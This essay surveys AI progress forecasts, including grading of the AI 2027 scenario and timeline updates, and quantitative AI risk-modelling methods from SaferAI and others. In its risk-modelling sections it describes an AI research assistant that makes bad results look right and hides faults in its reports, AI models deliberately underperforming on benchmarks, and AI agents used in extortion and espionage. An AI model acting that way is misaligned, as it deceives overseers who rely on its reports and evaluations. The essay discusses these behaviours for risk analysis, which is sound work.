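Other people's forecasts help show whether 2025 was easy to predict. Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people, most with some experience in AI, predicted results for the end of 2025. Half of them expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030, so they were not typical of the public.

| Measure | Before | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
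| SWE-bench Verified | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey and *AI 2027* both predicted higher scores on SWE-bench Verified than AI models achieved. *AI 2027* did much better than the survey on revenue. The median respondent expected less revenue from three companies together than *AI 2027* predicted for one. The survey's error came partly from an out-of-date starting figure, as the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But even if respondents had started from that figure and expected revenue to triple, they would have predicted only $19.2 billion.

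Respondents also underestimated some risks. They put the probability that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from medium to high at 30%, and it did. But they overestimated how worried the public would become, perhaps because people who follow AI closely expect others to notice it too.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, and those who overestimated it, mostly the heads of AI companies, did so only slightly. By this standard, AI 2027 was a fairly good forecast, though it ran somewhat ahead of events in 2025.

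### The forecasts move back towards 2027

In 2026 the team's forecasts became earlier. The table shows the medians after each change, where the team stated them.

| Date | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |
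| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gives several reasons for the change in April. METR had improved its set of tasks, and new models had continued the fast trend in time horizons. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo was also impressed enough by Claude Opus 4.6 to lower the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one. With steady four-month doublings, that reduction alone would bring the date forward by about six months, so a good part of his change came from judgement rather than the measured trend.

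By August the team had become dissatisfied with time horizons, because nobody knew what horizon would correspond to an automated coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* adds two methods, one based on companies' revenue and one on coding uplift. The uplift method assumes that (uplift − 1) doubles at a steady rate. This quantity measures AI's contribution, since an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference.

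Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed (an uplift of 2), that uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

The threshold matters less in this method. Raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months, whereas the choice between Jurkovic's and Lifland's time horizons made a difference of 28 months even with steady doublings. But the forecast now depends heavily on the starting uplift. Kokotajlo treated an uplift of 1.04, from a study by METR, as roughly a lower bound, and Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4. The method gives early 2030 if it starts from 1.04 and September 2027 if it starts from 4.

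All three methods gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which struck him and made him somewhat more confident. The methods aren't fully independent, however, because he chose the inputs for all of them. The team says it tried not to look at the results before choosing values but may still have favoured ones that confirmed its views.

The team also regraded *AI 2027* and estimated that actual progress was 70% to 90% as fast as the story predicted. Part of this rise may come from dropping old predictions from the grading, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been so far behind. The story's account of mid-2026 fared worse than its account of early 2026. In particular, China had not visibly merged its companies' AI projects into one national effort.

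The largest change came on 10 November. METR had studied AI research inside Anthropic and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own safety policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

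Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which puts events five months ahead of the story. In February, AI's uplift to research had been far behind the story. The two measures differ, and the second comes from a single company, but the reversal shows the risk of assuming that one year's pace will continue into the next.

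All the forecasters on the team now think it likely that a *superhuman AI researcher* will arrive in 2027. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

The team based the new figures partly on conditional probability. It took the simulated futures from its model and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When the team also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, the date moved later, because this implied slower growth between the two months. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

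But even in the team's fastest forecast, made less than three months earlier, fewer than 4% of runs had a speed-up that large. The team was relying on the most extreme runs of a model that had just failed to predict the present. Discarding the runs that don't fit is a sensible correction if the model was wrong because of a bad input, but if its structure is wrong, the remaining runs may be misleading too. The team looked for the cause and reached no strong conclusion.

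METR's estimate is also hard for outsiders to check. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic redacted parts of the report. In *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), he agrees that forecasts should move earlier and thinks many people should have changed their minds months before, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

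### What the grades leave open

The grades show how well the team predicted the first part of the story, including revenue, computing power and benchmark scores. The story's most important claims are conditional and concern what happens later. One is that if AI automates coding, superintelligence follows within about a year. Nobody could score that claim in 2025, because AI had not yet automated coding.

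People may also agree about the early path but disagree about what it means. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil of Mechanize, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They disagree largely about whether high benchmark scores show that AI is close to doing real work, so we can't tell which of them is right from correct predictions of the scores.

The November evidence begins to test a later part of the story. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating. The second claim requires a strong feedback loop, in which better AI does more research and produces still better AI, even if computing power stays the same. Davidson considers METR's findings strong evidence for the first claim and moderate evidence for the second.

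The predictions graded so far don't help a reader choose between the two endings, because both endings follow from the same events in 2025 and 2026. They diverge only when OpenBrain and the government have to decide how to respond to evidence that their most advanced AI has the wrong aims. Suppose a reader who accepts the rest of the story gives the race ending a 60% chance and the slowdown ending 40% (invented figures). Learning that the events of 2025 and 2026 happened as described should not change those probabilities.

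## Turning stories of harm into risk estimates

The model behind *AI 2027* estimates when AI will gain certain abilities. A regulator also needs to know how much harm an ability would do, and AI companies' safety policies seldom include an estimate. OpenAI, for example, has a threshold for models that can give beginners "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. People can disagree about what counts as meaningful, and even with a clear definition, a regulator wouldn't know how many lives were at risk.

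*Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a summary of work by the research organisation SaferAI, compares this with nuclear safety before 1975. Engineers used to argue that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach the barriers, so regulators had to show that such accidents were unlikely enough to accept. A 1975 study by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated their probabilities. Critics attacked the study, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But it had found that seemingly minor events contributed most to the risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island that year developed from such events.

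SaferAI's researchers want AI safety to make the same change. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that scenarios and estimates depend on each other. People need estimates to weigh the risk in a scenario against a benefit, and analysts who have no scenario tend to estimate whatever is easiest to measure.

### SaferAI's six steps

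The method multiplies three quantities:

risk = frequency × probability of success × harm

The frequency of attacks is the number of attackers times the number of attempts each makes in a year. In an invented example, 50 criminal groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected damage is 50 × 20 × 0.02 × $1 million, or $20 million a year. Separating attackers from attempts is useful because AI might draw new people into crime or let existing criminals work faster.

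The analyst begins by choosing scenarios. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) classifies cyberattacks by attacker, target and method. This gives 560 combinations, far too many to study in detail. With help from four cybersecurity experts, the researchers chose nine, ranging from an amateur who diverts a company's invoice payments to a state agency that steals weapons designs.

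Next, the analyst splits each scenario into parameters. The analyst breaks the probability of success into a chain of steps, keeping a step only if failing at it would end the attack. Using more steps makes each question easier to answer, but experts may then imagine different ways of carrying out each step, so their combined answers may not describe any attack that could happen.

The third step is to estimate the risk without AI, mostly from past incidents. An outside expert then checks the figures. To test this check, the researchers sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasons for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer and only deliberate errors.

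Even the total damage from cybercrime is very uncertain. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* puts it at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between $100 billion and $1 trillion. If AI increased that damage by 20%, the increase would be about $100 billion a year on the central estimate, but could be from $20 billion to $200 billion across that range.

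Fourth, the analyst picks measurable signs of what AI can do, which SaferAI calls *key risk indicators*. The researchers considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two. Cybench contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains 40 security flaws found in real software. Trials that compare people working with and without AI would be more informative, but they are expensive and their results soon go out of date.

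The fifth step is to estimate how each parameter depends on the benchmark score. No data exist on this, so the researchers use *structured expert elicitation*, a set procedure for collecting experts' judgements. They show each expert a benchmark task and ask what the parameter would be if this were the hardest task an AI system could reliably solve. The expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and how confident they are that the true value lies between the two limits. Letting experts set their own confidence level is meant to make them less overconfident. The experts then discuss their answers as a group and give a second set of estimates privately.

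This takes a lot of work. One scenario had ten parameters and five levels of AI ability, so each expert had to provide up to 50 sets of figures per round. SaferAI spent $10,000 and eight weeks on that scenario.

Finally, a computer combines the answers by repeated random sampling, known as a *Monte Carlo simulation*. Each time, it picks one expert at random, draws a value for each parameter from that expert's ranges, and calculates the annual damage. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the total is. Taking all the values from one expert at a time keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, which reduces the problem of correlated errors described earlier but doesn't remove it, because the program still draws each of that expert's values independently.

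The simulation uses ranges because multiplying best guesses can give the wrong answer. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers fit a curve whose average is:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If an expert thinks there are most likely 4 groups of attackers, but could be as few as 2 or as many as 18, the average is (2 + 4 × 4 + 18) / 6, or 6 groups.

### Following a benchmark score through the network

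SaferAI represents each scenario as a Bayesian network. The benchmark score is at the top, and arrows lead from it to the parameters it helps to predict. Changing the score changes those parameters and, through them, the total.

The same structure works for accidents. In the worked example, a company's AI research assistant learns to make bad results look right. Suppose a benchmark measures how well AI models find gaps in automatic checks. A model with a higher score is more likely to exploit such gaps, and more companies adopt it because it is also more useful. All the figures below are invented, and the probabilities at the lower score come from the earlier chain of steps.

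| Parameter | Lower score | Higher score |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with such an assistant | 100 | 150 |
| Models each company releases in a year | 2 | 2 |
| The assistant makes bad results look right | 40% | 60% |
| If so, its report hides a serious fault | 40% | 50% |
| If so, the fault reaches users | 38% | 38% |
| Average cost of a fault | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected cost per year | $61 million | $171 million |

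The expected cost is 2.8 times as high. Because the parameters multiply, the analyst can use logarithms to work out each one's share of the increase. The extra companies account for 39%, the assistant's worse behaviour for 39%, and the hidden faults for 22%. SaferAI uses this calculation to show whether AI adds to risk mainly by making attacks more frequent, more successful or more damaging.

The score can be uncertain. An analyst who thinks there is a 70% chance of the lower score and a 30% chance of the higher one would estimate 0.7 × $61 million + 0.3 × $171 million, or about $94 million. One reason for doubt is that an AI system may score below its true ability, because the testers didn't try hard enough or because it deliberately held back. Every parameter that depends on the score would then be too low. Murray and colleagues expect this possibility to matter more than any other parameter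 in a large set of risk models.

The arrows from the score show predictions rather than causal effects, so a company that trained its assistant to fail the benchmark would lower the estimate without making its products safer.

### What the cyber models found

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk from the nine scenarios at three levels of AI ability: no useful AI, the best AI of late 2025, and a hypothetical AI that could reliably solve every task in two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. The late-2025 systems could solve 55% of Cybench tasks and 12.5% of BountyBench tasks.

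Human experts estimated only one scenario, in which a criminal group of about ten people extorts money from small and medium-sized businesses. Nine of the 43 experts invited took part. Their estimates implied that expected damage and the uncertainty around it would both grow as AI improved. A small number of very high simulated results raised the average so much that at least three-quarters of the results were below it. SaferAI's shorter summary charts the median of these results and the technical report charts the average, so the two could give readers very different impressions of the same estimates.

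For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five cybersecurity experts. They also tried it on the extortion scenario to compare it with the human experts. Its probability estimates were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

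In the models, the risk is higher with late-2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so this result doesn't mean that AI makes most kinds of cyberattack worse.

In the other two scenarios, extortion of large companies and espionage by a leading state, AI appeared to *reduce* the risk. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the reduction came from how it stated its uncertainty. It often gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which had long upper tails. Suppose that without AI there are most likely 2 successful attacks a year, but there could be anywhere from 1 to 15. By the formula above, the average is 4. If the estimate with AI is most likely 2.5, with a range of 2 to 3, the average is 2.5. The best guess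 has gone up, but the average has fallen by more than a third. (These figures are invented.)

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and consider the models more useful for comparisons. For instance, the step at which attackers most often fail changes as AI improves, so a company could use the models to decide which defences to strengthen first. But errors like the one above can also distort comparisons. The extortion scenario, the only one with human estimates, is the best place to look for such patterns.

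### Estimating the parts or the total

Fabien, commenting on SaferAI's summary, doubted that so many small estimates would be more accurate than asking experts directly how much damage a new AI system would do. Experts can allow for things the formula leaves out, such as far more people attempting attacks if they became very profitable, or victims improving their defences if they lost too much money.

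The modellers replied that experts found narrow questions easier to answer and agreed on them more readily. Fabien thought this agreement was a poor reason to prefer the method. If experts agree about every part but disagree about the total, they disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers have settled that question for them by choosing the model. The modellers answered that experts asked only for a total may be imagining different attacks, so some of their apparent disagreement is misunderstanding. They also cited older studies in which estimating the parts gave better results, but accepted that these might not apply to AI.

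Both sides have a point, and a simple experiment would help. SaferAI could ask the same experts to estimate both the parts and the total, then investigate any large difference, much as an analyst can compare a forecaster's step-by-step estimate with the same person's direct one. The modellers say they would like to do this but have lacked the time and money.

In two other studies, experts estimated harm directly under a stated condition. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines a risk model with a small survey of cybersecurity experts and forecasters. It covers programs that spread by themselves and destroy data, like those that did enormous damage in 2017. The condition was that AI would let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers do the hardest part of building such a worm. Under that condition, the median respondent thought the chance of at least one worm causing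 $10 billion of damage in 2026 would roughly triple. Expected total damage would rise two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. GovAI ran the survey in 2025, before the release of Claude Mythos, an AI model with much stronger hacking abilities. The conditional estimate is still useful because it didn't require guessing when such a model would arrive.

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey on biological risk, described in the first section, can also be turned into an estimate of harm. It covered epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people, so multiplying each of the median expert's probabilities by 100,000 gives the minimum expected deaths per year.

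| Condition | Median expert's yearly probability | Expected deaths per year (at least) |
|---|---|---|
| No condition stated | 0.3% | 300 |
| Language models pass a capability threshold | 1.5% | 1,500 |
| They pass it, with safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of gene orders | 0.4% | 400 |

The threshold raises the risk fivefold, and the two measures together remove about 90% of that increase. The real expected number of deaths would be higher in every row, because an epidemic could kill far more than 100,000 people.

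The survey's figures combine the effects of the two measures. A step-by-step model could separate them, since screening makes it harder to obtain genetic material, while safeguards make it harder to get expert help from an AI model. SaferAI's cyber models leave out safeguards and assume that attackers have unrestricted access to AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding the probability that an attacker gets access. This probability applies only to the extra risk that AI creates, because attackers who can't use AI will still carry out the attacks they could manage without it.

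### Dark speculation

All these estimates begin with an event that someone has already thought of. SaferAI's researchers admit that they favoured attacks that had been common in the past and might miss new ones. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) consider this the main weakness of AI risk analysis. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong with advanced AI. By contrast, regulators assessing a new drug may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to detect it.

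Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into three classes:

- events that nobody has imagined
- events that people have imagined but that have not happened
- events that have happened

They propose having one team write detailed stories of catastrophes, which moves events from the first class into the second. The stories should explain what causes each event and what might prevent or limit it. A separate team of insurance underwriters, who price risks, then estimates how likely each event is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers combine the results, and the process repeats.

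The proposal extends an exercise American insurers already do. Under the law on terrorism insurance, the government gives them a hypothetical attack and asks what it would cost them. In the 2024 exercise, a car bomb spreads radioactive material over part of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on Tuesday, 19 September 2023. The instructions specify the street corner, the wind direction and the districts affected. Insurers estimate property damage, lost business income and medical costs for workers in the area.

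They need this much detail because the cost depends on which buildings are in the affected area and how many people are at work. But the Atlanta exercise covers only the cost of the attack, not its probability. The probability of a bomb at that corner at that hour is practically zero, and estimating its cost doesn't show how often to expect such attacks. The underwriters would have to use the story to estimate the damage and then judge the probability of a much broader event, such as a radioactive attack on any large American city.

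Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model, the *compound Poisson process*. Events happen at random at a steady average rate, and each causes a loss of random size. The total loss by time *t* is:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

N(t) is the number of events up to time t, and each Z is the loss from one event. In the simplest version, the size of a loss doesn't depend on how many events there are, so the expected loss per year is the average number of events per year times the average loss per event.

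Some invented figures show why it matters to include harms that have only been imagined. Suppose AI has been causing two accidents a year that cost $50 million each, or $100 million a year in total. A story then leads underwriters to consider a disaster that has never happened. They estimate that it would happen once in 50 years on average and cost $50 billion, which adds $1 billion a year to the expected loss. An analyst who counted only past events would have missed more than 90% of the expected loss. That analyst's record would probably look good for a long time, because there is an 82% chance that the disaster won't happen in the next ten years.

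Adding imagined events doesn't always make people more worried. Someone who has heard a frightening story may already think it quite likely, and an underwriter who examines each cause in turn may give it a much lower probability.

Carpenter and colleagues conclude from their analysis of the model that the two teams should be independent. The experiments on imagination described earlier support this, because people who had pictured an event tended to think it more likely. Writers who had spent weeks on a catastrophe would therefore be a poor choice to estimate its probability. A writer who also had to defend the probabilities might avoid strange ideas from the start. The underwriters still have to read the stories, though, and a well-written one could influence them too. They could reduce this effect by estimating the probability of the broad event before reading the detailed version.

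The process could also exaggerate the total risk. Ten stories about AI disabling a power grid may describe the same danger in different ways, and adding up their probabilities would count it several times. The decision-makers would have to group overlapping stories first. They would still have no estimate for events that nobody had imagined, although they could record how often real accidents matched none of the stories.

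### What the estimates leave out

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the difficulties that 22 experts discussed at a workshop. Several of its authors work at SaferAI, so it is partly a criticism of their own method.

Data are scarce at every stage. A benchmark can show that an AI system has an ability, but not how often anyone will use that ability to do harm. Companies tend to publicise successes more than failures, and reports of a cyberattack seldom record whether AI helped. As more attackers use AI, it will become harder to find out what they could have done without it. Researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and give AI to only some of them, as Active Site did in the laboratory trial described earlier.

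Experts can't fully make up for this, because their judgements need data too. In SaferAI's study, one expert's estimate for a parameter with AI was a third of its value without AI, apparently because the expert had overlooked the figure supplied. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Language models can answer thousands of questions cheaply, but their mistakes may be harder to notice. Claude's five characters agreed with each other more than the human experts did, perhaps only because one model was playing them all. Murray and colleagues had a cybersecurity expert check all of Claude's estimates for implausible answers, and they expect language models to improve as forecasters.

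Most current risk models also treat their parameters as independent. With ten parameters, there are 45 pairs that might be related. If the success rate tends to be higher when there are more attempts, multiplying the two averages gives an answer that is too low, as it did for the 1,000 companies earlier. SaferAI's modellers know that success could attract more attackers, but including such links would mean asking experts for more figures, and poor estimates of the links might make the result worse.

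A further problem is that attackers and defenders respond to each other. SaferAI's models assume that defences stay the same, partly because the researchers expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks that include defences, so that a government could see when the risk crosses a limit it has set. But an ordinary Bayesian network can't contain loops, such as attacks leading to better defences, which then lead to new attacks. An analyst can represent this loop by using separate variables for each year, but the network becomes much larger. The probability tables also grow quickly with the number of causes, so a yes-or-no variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities.

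Murray and colleagues defend their reliance on familiar attacks on the grounds that they look only 12 months ahead, when new kinds of attack should be a small part of the total. Events in 2025 suggest that attacks can change a lot within a year. Early that year, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI agent to extort money from 17 organisations within a month. By November, Anthropic had found a Chinese state-sponsored group whose AI independently carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

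Rare disasters complicate risk estimates even in familiar scenarios. SaferAI's ranges show experts' uncertainty about the average yearly damage, not how much the damage varies from year to year. An average of $1 billion could mean $1 billion every year, or $100 billion once a century and nothing in between. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates risk when a few extreme events cause most of the damage, and recommend modelling those events separately. Underwriters working from detailed catastrophe stories could provide some of the estimates.

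The modellers' main defence is that explicit numbers make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicted a tenfold increase in damage and the yearly figures barely changed, something in the model would clearly be wrong. SaferAI had not yet compared its models with real incidents when it published its summary, but outsiders could check one of them. It implies that once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, each criminal group will carry out many more extortion attacks, enough for security companies to notice. The researchers also want to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers. A failed prediction wouldn't always show which assumption was wrong, since defences and AI systems would both have changed in the meantime.

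Touzet and colleagues looked at five other industries, including nuclear power and aviation, and found that regulators in each combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the events they consider unacceptable. Nobody can yet give comparable guarantees for AI, because developers don't understand the inner workings of their systems well enough.

SaferAI does not claim that its method works for diffuse harms, such as disruption to the labour market, and the workshop paper also leaves these out. To use the risk formula, an analyst must be able to count events and estimate the harm from each. If AI slowly reduces the demand for junior office workers, there is no attack or accident to count, and each company's decision may do little harm by itself. Forecasters can still estimate the employment rate among recent graduates in 2030 under two different AI policies, as long as they account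 for other differences between a country that adopts one policy and a country that adopts the other.
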